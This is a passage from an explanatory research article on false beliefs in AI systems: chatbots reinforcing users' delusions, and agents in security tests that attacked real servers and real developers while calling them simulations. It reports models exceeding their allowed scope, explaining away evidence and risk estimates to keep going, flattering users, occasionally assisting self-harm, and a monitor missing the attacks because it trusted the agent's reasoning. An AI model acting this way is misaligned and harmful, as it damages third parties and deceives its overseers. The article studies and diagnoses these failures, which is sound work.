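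Nicholls and colleagues describe the difference as inheriting a worldview versus evaluating evidence. A model can evidently do either with the same text, depending on how developers have trained it. The comparison is limited because the researchers generated only one answer for almost every combination of model, history and message. The longer history was also more extreme, so length alone may not explain the change.

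The most realistic test is *DelusionEval* (2026), by Moore, Mock and colleagues, which uses 589 passages from the real chat logs of 18 users, mostly about 20 messages long. After each user message, the model being tested wrote a reply, which the researchers replaced with the original before moving on to the next message. A judge model checked the new replies for 16 behaviours.

The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, in 86.2% of their replies in these passages. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the passages, the figure was 50.3%. For GPT-5.4 it was 15.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.1% and for a version of Grok 4.20 about 70%. The original figure is inflated because the researchers chose passages in which things had gone wrong, so a second attempt would usually look better. Larger models weren't reliably safer, and more reasoning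 made little difference.

Adding another 100 messages of earlier conversation raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, after allowing for how often the earlier replies had already shown it. GPT-5.4 was among the models that got worse with more history, unlike GPT-5.2 in the experiment with Lee. Real conversations may contain fewer obvious warning signs than a story written to escalate.

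### Does the model believe it?

A model that voices a delusion without believing it should keep its ordinary beliefs and use them when the situation changes, and several models did. In *DelusionEval*, a Qwen model wrote in its chain of thought that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that it was alive within the narrative. Grok sometimes noted in its reasoning that the user seemed to be role-playing, and played along without asking whether they were.

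Gemini is the most revealing case because it reinforced Lee's delusion while evidently keeping the knowledge it needed to reject it. With Lee's full history in its context, it agreed that it could feel his thoughts arriving and called his medication a voltage regulator. But it also advised him not to send his family a letter about the simulation, because they would see a "mental breakdown", so it could still predict what people outside the conversation would conclude. When the researchers revealed that this was a test, Gemini immediately listed the signs of a crisis that it had failed to act on. These responses fit Sturgeon's finding that role-play changes models' outputs much more than their internal representations of the claims.

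The other evidence is harder to explain as playing along with the user, because the chatbot defended the claim when the user was wavering. When Lee wondered whether he was unwell, a purely sycophantic model should have agreed with his doubt, but GPT-4o told him that the glitches were real and that their understanding of the simulation was logical. ChatGPT responded similarly when Brooks kept asking for reassurance that he wasn't deluding himself.

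This might still be sycophancy, if the model took the question as a request for comfort. Someone who has spent weeks on a theory and asks whether it is real probably hopes to hear yes. Or the model may have been continuing the character established earlier in the conversation. Shnaidman's experiments also suggest that a model can keep giving a false answer after the user retracts it, because the earlier messages are still in its context.

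In the conversation with Lee, GPT-4o came close to believing in the simulation in the functional sense, and it kept defending its behaviour after the researchers revealed the test. But its claims about being conscious reversed completely between an empty context and the full one, so any belief it held was specific to that conversation. ChatGPT also stopped supporting the claim once Brooks brought it an outside opinion, so whatever sustained the claim was not very resistant to correction.

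A better test would remove the model's usual incentive to please the user. After a spiral, researchers could have the user sincerely withdraw the claim, supply strong evidence against it, and then set a practical task in which acting on the delusion would please nobody. These studies measured what models wrote to users who still at least half believed the claims, and none of them examined the models' internal activity.

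### Whose delusion is it?

Psychiatrists have long described delusions shared by two people, known as folie à deux. In the classic case, a psychotic person passes the delusion to someone close to them who isn't psychotic. Dohnány and colleagues (2026) use the term "technological folie à deux" for the loop in which a user and a chatbot amplify each other's beliefs.

The comparison captures the feedback between user and chatbot, but it is unclear who plays which part. Mehta and colleagues cast the user as starting with the false belief and the chatbot as reinforcing it. Nielsen and Osler read the comparison as making the chatbot the psychotic partner. They object that it is peculiar to attribute psychosis to an AI, and conclude that the comparison is "more figurative than accurate". In their view, a chatbot has no perspective of its own and no stake in how things are, so what it says can feel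 to the user like another person's independent judgement without being one.

That is a fair objection to calling the chatbot psychotic. It doesn't settle whether a chatbot can hold a false belief in the functional sense, because such a belief requires neither a stake in the world nor experience of it.

*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) avoids the question by starting from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend beyond the brain. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's who writes addresses in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory. On this theory, the notebook is part of Otto's remembering. Likewise, if someone constantly thinks things through with a chatbot, a delusion can be part of a thinking process that includes both of them. How far this applies depends on how much the person uses and trusts the chatbot and how closely it is tailored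 to them.

Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a Sith assassin, like the villains in *Star Wars*. His companion chatbot told him that he was well trained and that his plan could work. Osler thinks chatbots are unusual because they can both store a plan, as a notebook would, and endorse it, as a friend might.

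Her account explains how a delusion can depend on a chatbot that believes nothing, just as Otto can go to the wrong address because of a misprint in his notebook. But it doesn't predict what the chatbot would do on its own. A notebook does nothing without its user, whereas a chatbot might go on promoting the theory if someone else took over the conversation. Mehta's finding about self-influence suggests that it might, at least for a few turns.

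### Harm to users, and what caused it

The number of people affected is uncertain. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues calculate that this is roughly 560,000 people a week. Nobody outside the company has checked the estimate, and it doesn't show how many of these people had delusions involving the chatbot. The Human Line Project, the support group that supplied many of the logs, had documented almost 300 cases of spiralling by early 2026. Chandra and colleagues cite reporting that links serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

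The logs contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Moore and colleagues found that the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%.

Researchers have not settled whether chatbots cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. People have worked new technology into their delusions for at least two centuries, and someone who is becoming ill may sleep less, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot more. Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could easily induce psychosis from nothing, so many people use them that we should already see a rise in cases. That argument depends on reliable statistics, and they say that systematic research is lacking. It also doesn't rule out that chatbots make an existing vulnerability worse.

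An experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical, so the evidence comes from case reports, clinical notes and donated chat logs. In those logs, chatbots' messages help predict users' later ones. This is consistent with chatbots contributing to the delusions, but a worsening illness that shaped both users' messages and chatbots' replies could produce some of the same pattern.

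## What happens when an AI agent is wrong about its own situation?

An AI agent that misjudges its own situation can do serious harm while describing its actions as harmless. To act sensibly, an agent needs some idea of what day it is, whether the systems it can reach are real, and what it is allowed to do to them. Mistakes about these things can develop without a user's encouragement, because an agent can work for hours with little in its context except its own actions and their results.

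The best evidence comes from 2026, when several of Anthropic's models attacked real computer systems during security tests, and some kept calling those systems a simulation. Chatbots had already made simpler mistakes of this kind.

### Wrong about the date, or about being a person

In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Screenshots of the conversation show the chatbot answering that the film, released in December 2022, wasn't out yet. It gave the correct date, in February 2023, but told the user to wait about ten months. When the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot then insisted that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone had a virus or the wrong settings, and asked for an apology.

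Gemini 3 made much the same mistake in 2025, when it dismissed news articles Karpathy showed it as fakes. Some doubt about the date is reasonable for a model. Companies release models months after the training data ends, and people keep using them long afterward, so a model should expect the present to be later than anything it has read about, without knowing how much later. Gemini's lack of an internet connection justified doubt about the date, but not certainty that the year was 2024. Bing's chatbot had less reason for its mistake, because it had just given the right date.

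An AI agent can also be wrong about what it is. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office, an experiment called Project Vend. According to Anthropic's account, the model described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the model responded irritably and threatened to find another supplier. It claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

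Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the model tried to email Anthropic's security staff. Then it noticed it was April Fools' Day. Its notes described a meeting with the security staff that never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. It gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop. The model had replaced one false belief with another that explained the first. Anthropic couldn't say why the episode began or how it ended.

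### Three models on the open internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. All four happened during a common kind of security test, in which a model must break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake. In the two-factor account, the prompt was the source of the false idea. Three of the incidents, each involving a different model, are useful to compare.

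In one incident described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation. Early in the run, it remarked that one site's protections seemed like those of the real internet. In its next step, it reasoned that publishing malicious software on the real site would be wrong, then decided that the site was probably a simulation. It believed it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, and because the systems showed the year as 2026. When security companies' scanners later installed the software, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

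A 2026 date is a poor reason for a model to suspect a simulation, even if the model has read nothing from 2026. A real computer in 2026 shows that year, and so does a simulation unless somebody changes its clock, so the date is evidence of a simulation only if the model is already sure that the year is 2025.

When its practice target shut down partway through the test, an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5 ran experiments to find out whether the internet it could reach was real. The results were mixed. For example, the security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back suspiciously fast. The model decided it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet and attacked what it took for other contestants' practice targets. About 600 actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company off limits and stopped.

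Claude Opus 4.7 found a company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It recognized that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it could reach the company from the test network. When investigators later inserted questions into the transcript, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. When they then asked who had given this permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission.

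### What fresh instances made of the evidence

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet at all, the investigators showed the tool results from its run to fresh instances of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the context. The fresh instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only three of them, or about 1%, that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

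The comparison isn't entirely even, because the fresh instances had to answer a question that the running model could skip. But that explains little of the gap, because when the running model did take a side, it almost always favored the simulation explanation.

A more important difference is that the fresh instances hadn't read that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its instructions should start by expecting a simulation, and can reasonably keep that view after a few realistic results. Suppose the odds in favour of a simulation start at 99 to 1, and each result is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent results would lower the probability of a simulation to about 9%. But if one elaborate simulation would produce all ten, they are little more evidence than a single result, like the ten news articles that one prankster could have forged. Mythos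 5 explained its results this way when it described the sites it had found as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

But trust in the prompt can't be the whole explanation. People who are confident of something for other reasons can still admit that a particular piece of evidence counts against their belief, and Mythos 5 almost never did. The research model was less one-sided. During the run, it read 31% of the evidence from its experiments as signs of a real system, while its fresh instances read 66% that way. Whenever the investigators raised the bias, it admitted it at least partly, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real.

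Mythos 5 also became more entrenched in its view as it worked. The investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. About 180 actions later, around 15% did. The share fell almost to zero after the system first replaced the context with a summary of the work so far, a routine step in long tasks, and rose to about 40% after the second summary. So the model's answer depended on what was in its context.

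### More doubt, same behaviour

The investigators also edited the transcripts at key moments and let the models continue from there, usually many times. If a model attacks only because it thinks its target is simulated, better evidence that the target is real should make it stop more often.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that a site was real, just as the model committed to its plan | It wrote that the site might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but went ahead in about 45% either way |
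| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never went ahead by the same route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
| Research model | An invented name in place of the real company's | It never stopped within ten actions, compared with 5.5% of replays before the change |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | It stopped in every replay |
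| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It accessed the company's systems in 67% of replays instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It accessed them in 23%, mostly just to read pages |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | It never accessed them |

Opus 4.7 was wrong about whether it had permission, but this belief was hardly entrenched, because evidence about permission corrected it. It had mostly overlooked the issue, raising the question of who owned the system or had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of replays.

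The research model was probably lucky to stop when it did. A 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions would give it about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions, if each stretch were independent of the last. But if a model that fails to stop once tends to fail again, it could continue indefinitely, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The research model seemed reluctant to attack real systems. When the investigators added an instruction that it could end a broken test without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

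Mythos 5's behaviour is the hardest to interpret, because stronger evidence changed what it wrote but not what it did. A careful agent should have stopped even if it still thought it was more likely to be in a simulation. Suppose finding the hidden text earns one point and attacking a real organisation loses 100. The attack is then not worth the risk if the chance that the organisation is real is above about 1%.

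In one replay, Mythos 5 put that chance at 5%. When an investigator asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. It backed away from its estimate in this way in 56% of such exchanges, and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. The model adjusted its estimate to fit its plan, when it should have adjusted the plan.

The model's own work also made instructions less effective. When the investigators inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% if three more turns of its own work followed.

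### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. UK AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of its tests, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted out of scope in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it targeted real people who ran small open-source software projects, whom it called personas.

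Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI researchers as not yet sure to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. In a passage of reasoning that appears in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model decided that the year was probably 2026 and that GitHub, the website hosting the projects, was real, but it still treated the developers as part of the test. In the other incident, the date had been one of its reasons for believing it was in a simulation. Here it rejected that reason and still reached a similar conclusion.

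Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, measured how much evidence would stop the attack. They edited the summary the model worked from, first removing misleading words such as "persona" and then adding up to 16 clarifications. One clarification was that a developer's account was much older than the exercise. They then either asked the model questions about the developer or let it continue, with another model simulating its tools so that nobody was harmed.

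With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 stated the truth when asked but acted as if it were false, so in the functional sense it had no consistent belief either way. This is almost the reverse of a circumscribed delusion, in which the patient states a false belief but acts as if it were untrue.

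The size of this gap depends on what the models are asked. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear for just three models, including Mythos 5. The question may also prompt a model to consider something it had ignored while working, in which case its answer doesn't show what it believed a moment earlier.

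Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the developer was simulated were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. In others it argued that a proper contest would never direct it to attack a stranger, so the developer couldn't be one. This reasoning works only if the contest had directed it there. It also took the fact that independent websites agreed on the date as a sign of a very good simulation.

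All of these invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave them more often than any other model tested. It also became more likely to call the developer simulated as the attack went on. Another model reviewed 25 of these runs and found that new results were evidence against any link between the developer and the exercise in 18, and evidence for a link in only one.

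### A delusion, an excuse or biased reasoning?

Anthropic first attributed the incidents to a false belief. In July, it wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they encountered were simulations, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend). By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning as one of two main failures, although it still partly blamed the misleading prompt.

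In September, Anthropic withdrew the July inference, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence selectively to justify what they were doing. It has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to the transcripts for a separate investigation.

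Mythos 5's talk of a simulation would be an excuse only if the model knew the environment was real, and there are some hints that it did. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. The investigators also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tool's output described the environment as real.

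Neither result is strong. The tool can produce false descriptions, and even its most suggestive phrases, such as those about the model building a justification for continuing, may only summarise what the model is writing. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and the model never tried to hide its actions. The model also changed course when it read the one flat statement that the host was on the public internet. That fits poorly with the idea that it was making an excuse, because a model that already knew this would have had no reason to change course.

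The effect of that statement is also evidence against a delusion, because one line of text shouldn't be enough to correct a delusion. It is strange that the line worked when hours of genuine evidence had not, but models often defer to an authoritative statement in their context, as they did in the experiments with implanted facts. The 16 clarifications may have failed because they were scattered through a long summary that otherwise described the attack as work in progress.

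Biased reasoning fits the evidence best. The model was able to evaluate its evidence, since fresh instances of it did so, and it read that evidence differently only in the context of the task. Its errors all favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task. If so, the model did have a false belief of a kind, but the belief was at least as much a result of its plan as a reason for it.

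The errors may also have all pointed in one direction because of a habit learned in training. Many of the environments in which developers train models really are simulations, so a model may have learned to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure, whatever it is trying to do. To distinguish this habit from a motive, researchers could reverse the incentive by setting a task that counts only if the model does it on the real internet, then check whether the model now treats the same evidence as real. It would still say it was in a simulation if the cause were habit, but not if it were a motive.

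Investigators can also give different models the same input from these incidents, which allows a comparison like the one between Capgras patients and people with frontal damage. Anthropic placed nine models at the point in the transcript where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 declined to take the next step in about 23% of replays, most of the others declined in more than half, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 declined in all of them. The false input was therefore not enough by itself, and something about Mythos 5 also contributed, as two-factor theorists would expect. But only Mythos 5 was continuing from its own words, and models reject other people's mistakes more readily than their own.

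### Later models

Newer models did better in simulated versions of the incidents. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In 100 scenarios that AISI's researchers built, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1.

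These figures are hard to interpret because the models could often tell that something was artificial. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools were returning fabricated results. In Anthropic's simulations, every model that did severe harm first described its surroundings, or at least the people in them, as fake. The models' reasoning was therefore more accurate than in the real incidents, but a model that often can't tell a simulation from reality shouldn't rely on such reasoning.

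Recognising a test can also make a model look better than it is. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of AISI's runs that the task might be testing its alignment. Anthropic's later models suspected this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether those models were safer or just better at noticing the test. The trend seems to be continuing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

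Anthropic also measured biased reasoning directly, in 12 scenarios designed to provoke it. Another model scored each run from 1 for no bias to 10 for severe bias. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. But older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 scored higher than Mythos 5, so bias alone can't explain why Mythos 5 did so much damage. Mythos 5 was also more reckless and more capable than those older models.

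Training seems to have made a difference. Anthropic had built deliberately impossible training tasks in which it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of training and trained it with a larger set of such tasks. The copy's average bias score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

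This supports the idea that pressure to finish a task drives the bias, but the history of Mythos 5's training supports it less well. Anthropic found milder forms of the biased reasoning in a few percent of training episodes, and the rate fell as training went on. If the training had rewarded that reasoning, it should have become more common. Anthropic hasn't identified a root cause.

The prompt is easier to fix. In August, Anthropic advised its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves internet access on by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the description becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that anything it reaches must be simulated.

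Biased reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic uses a monitor model to review agents' work afterwards for sabotage and recklessness. When Anthropic tested the monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as a simulation. Without the chain of thought, it flagged about half. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, because the monitor caught the research model only through reasoning passages where that model recognized the harm.

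## How can an entrenched false belief be told from lying, role-play and ignorance?

A single false answer doesn't show why a model gave it. The model may believe the claim, or it may be lying, playing a part, agreeing with the user or guessing. Investigators have to change the conditions and see whether the answer changes too.

Naming the behaviour doesn't replace that work. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), by Nell Watson and Ali Hessami, catalogues 32 disorders of AI systems, much as a psychiatric manual would. Synthetic confabulation, for example, is when a model presents plausible falsehoods as fact. Such names help people report similar incidents consistently, and the comparison with psychiatry may suggest causes worth testing. But a guess that changes on the next try can look the same at first as an error that the model would keep defending.

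Researchers have published tests that bear on each explanation, and the tests can be put in a sensible order, with the hardest to interpret last:

1. Establish the truth independently.
2. Ask again in new words.
3. Ask a fresh instance.
4. Change who appears to be asking or watching.
5. Present contrary evidence, from weak to strong.
6. Test an indirect consequence and an action.
7. Read the model's internal activity.

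Nobody seems to have validated this sequence on cases where the right diagnosis is known. The expected results below are predictions based on definitions and separate experiments.

| Explanation | New words | Fresh instance | Different asker or audience | Strong contrary evidence | Action with nobody to please or deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched belief | Same claim | Same claim if it is in the weights, truth if it is only in the context | Same claim | Keeps the claim | Relies on the claim |
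| Lying | Same claim while the motive lasts | Truth, unless training supplied the motive | Truth once the motive is gone | Admits the lie or changes the story | Relies on the truth |
| Role-play | Same claim while in character | Truth | Truth when asked to drop the role | Works it into the story | Relies on the truth outside the story |
| Sycophancy | Follows the user's opinion | Truth if the question is neutral | Changes with the asker's view | Drops the claim if the user does | Relies on the truth |
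| Ignorance | Answers vary | Answers vary | No pattern | Accepts it | No consistent pattern |
| Biased reasoning | Same claim while the task depends on it | Reads the evidence correctly | Little change | Explains it away if it threatens the task | Does whatever completes the task |

### The facts, then the same question in new words

Investigators first need evidence from outside the model, such as a measurement or an official record. A second language model is an unreliable check because it may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. Investigators should also check whether the model could have known the answer. If the event happened after its training data ended and nothing in the context mentions it, ignorance is the most likely explanation.

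Next, they ask the question several times in different words. Answers that vary point to ignorance. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues introduced a way to measure this variation. A model answers the same question several times, and a program groups the answers that mean the same thing. If $p_i$ is the share of answers with meaning $i$, the semantic entropy is:

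$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Ten answers split evenly among five meanings have an entropy of about 1.6, while ten that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0, even if their wording differs.

Guesses tend to have high entropy, but a falsehood that the model repeats every time scores 0, just as knowledge does. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch arbitrary errors, not errors that a model makes consistently because of its training. A score of 0 makes guessing unlikely but does not rule out the other explanations.

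The new wording should also leave out any hint of what the user thinks. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether a hint had caused a model's wrong answer. They showed a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, then a final question with the mark beside a wrong one. They also asked the final question without the misleading mark. If the model then answered correctly, the mark had misled it, but if it gave the same wrong answer, the error had another source.

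The same comparison works for a user's opinion. An error that disappears when the opinion does is probably sycophancy.

### A worked example with fresh instances

Suppose an agent that runs an unheated warehouse says that the forklifts' lithium-ion batteries can safely charge below freezing. The manual forbids this because it damages the cells. Investigators copy the transcript and ask the question 50 times from that point, and the agent gives the false answer 46 times. They then put the same question to fresh instances, with and without parts of the transcript. These invented figures show two ways the results might turn out:

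| What the instance sees before the question | False answers out of 50 if the belief is in the weights | False answers out of 50 if it is only in the context |
|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript | 46 | 46 |
| Nothing | 45 | 3 |
| The transcript without the agent's own words | 45 | 6 |
| The whole transcript, then the manual's warning | 40 | 38 |
| Only the manual's warning | 38 | 1 |

The agent looks equally convinced whether or not its false belief depends on its context, so investigators tell the two cases apart by questioning fresh instances without that context. If 45 of 50 fresh instances give the false answer, the underlying rate is probably between 78% and 97%. If only three do, the rate is probably between 1% and 17%, and chance can't explain a difference that large.

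The third row shows which part of the context the belief comes from. When the belief is only in the context, removing the agent's own words nearly eliminates it, so the belief comes mostly from those words and little from the documents the agent read.

The last two rows test entrenchment. Whether the belief is in the weights or only in the context, the agent mostly keeps its claim after reading the warning. Fresh instances also resist the warning if the belief is in the weights, but almost all of them accept it if the belief is only in the context, so in that case the agent's resistance must come from the context too.

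Results may be mixed. If 20 of 50 fresh instances gave the false answer, the weights would contain a tendency toward it that the context had strengthened. Investigators should clear the agent's memory file before the test, in case the agent saved the claim there.

A fresh instance may also disagree because it has less information. If the agent had read in the transcript that these batteries have built-in heaters, it might have had a good reason for its answer. Investigators can check by showing fresh instances each piece of evidence separately, as Anthropic did after the 2026 incidents. If fresh instances interpret the same evidence correctly, the running agent misused it. Either biased reasoning or an entrenched belief held in the context could explain that result.

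### Tracing a belief to its training

If fresh instances share the belief, investigators may want to know whether someone trained the model on it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that investigators can often tell by comparing the model's activations with those of its earlier version, even on text unrelated to the training.

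The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the activity in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. They then subtracted one from the other and averaged the result:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{trained}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the activity at position $j$ of text $i$, and $N$ is the number of texts. If the extra training had no consistent effect on unrelated text, the average would be close to zero.

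To interpret the difference, they used a tool that translated it into likely words, which for a model trained on false baking advice included "culinary". They also amplified the difference and steered the model with it while the model answered ordinary requests. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the baking model started writing about a method for baking cakes.

Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what 33 models had learned in their extra training. Twenty of the models had learned false facts. With the clues and five questions to each model, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models. Without the clues, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 questions. It found specific details for 30% of the models with the clues and 1% without.

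The method works much less well when the training data are varied. In three small models, mixing in one ordinary document for every ten about the false claim weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of the two kinds of document, the agent no longer reliably identified even the subject. Slocum and colleagues used equal numbers when they implanted their false facts, so someone who followed their procedure might escape detection.

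The traces also don't show that a model believes anything false, since training only on accurate baking advice would presumably leave similar ones. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, so the method probably wouldn't detect a misconception a model picked up from the web.

### Who is asking, and who is watching

A model should state a sincere belief whoever is asking, but it needs a reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for lies by first finding out what a model believes, then putting it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. It measures accuracy by whether the belief matches the facts, and honesty by whether the statement under pressure matches the belief.

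A model with an entrenched false belief should therefore score as honest but inaccurate, because it gives the same wrong answer before and under pressure, whereas a lying model gives the right answer first and a wrong one under pressure. Scale Labs, which hosts the benchmark's leaderboard, notes that older tests such as TruthfulQA measure a model's knowledge, not whether it will contradict its beliefs when it has an incentive to lie.

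Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. In a post about *The MASK Benchmark*, they reported that models lied between 20% and 60% of the time under pressure. Telling the models always to be honest improved honesty by about 12%. These figures are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to today's models. But the instruction is still a useful addition to the procedure, since a model that is sincerely mistaken should give the same false answer after being told to be honest.

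Some answers that MASK counts as lies may have another cause. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of scenario in the benchmark, including one where the model has already stated a falsehood and may stick to it, and one where it has to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Models often build on mistakes in their context without any motive to deceive, and continuing someone else's draft is close to role-play. An answer that contradicts the one the model gives to a neutral prompt shows that the claim isn't a stable belief, but that alone doesn't make it a lie.

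Investigators can separate role-play from lying by asking the model to leave any story aside and answer in its own voice. A model that is only playing a part has no reason to repeat the claim, whereas a lying model still has its motive. Investigators can also tell the model that nobody else will read its answer, as Anthropic did when it described its questions to Mythos 5 as private notes. The model then admitted possible harm more often, which is evidence against a settled belief. But calling a question private may suggest that the questioner expects a confession, so part of the change could be sycophancy.

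### Graded evidence, then action

Resistance to a weak objection is very little evidence that a belief is entrenched. In the warehouse example, investigators could start with a user who merely doubts the claim, then quote an unnamed engineer, then show the page from the manual, and finally provide records of batteries that failed after charging in the cold. Each objection should go to a separate copy of the transcript, because the agent's reply to one may affect its response to the next.

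Correct beliefs resist pressure too, so the investigators need a comparison. They could choose a true claim that the agent makes with similar confidence, and forge evidence against it that matches the kind and quality of the real evidence against the false claim. Suppose the agent gives up the true claim in 45 of 50 attempts when it sees a forged page from the manual, but gives up the false claim in only 10 of 50 when it sees the real page. Its resistance is then specific to the false claim. If it gives up both equally often, it may defer to documents in general, as the models with implanted beliefs tended to do.

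Biased reasoning should depend on what the agent has to gain. Suppose it must have the forklifts ready by morning and can do so only by charging them overnight. The investigators could move the deadline to the afternoon, when the warehouse is warm. An entrenched belief should survive this change, so if the agent now accepts the manual's warning, the deadline was probably distorting its judgement.

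The investigators can then test an indirect consequence of the claim without mentioning the temperature question. For example, they might ask the agent to estimate next year's spending on batteries. If it believes the claim, its estimate should leave out the damage from winter charging. Research on belief depth uses the same kind of indirect task.

Finally, the agent controls the chargers in a simulated warehouse where the temperature is −5°C at night. If the agent schedules charging overnight, it is acting on the claim that cold charging is safe. If it makes that claim to the operators but waits for the warehouse to warm up, it is probably lying or role-playing.

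Mythos 5 often said that an attack would harm a real person and then went ahead, so an action that fits a false belief doesn't prove that the agent holds it. The agent may be reckless, or may think that nothing in a simulation matters. Investigators need to consider both its statements and its actions, and should be cautious if it appears to recognise that it is being tested.

### Putting internal activity into words

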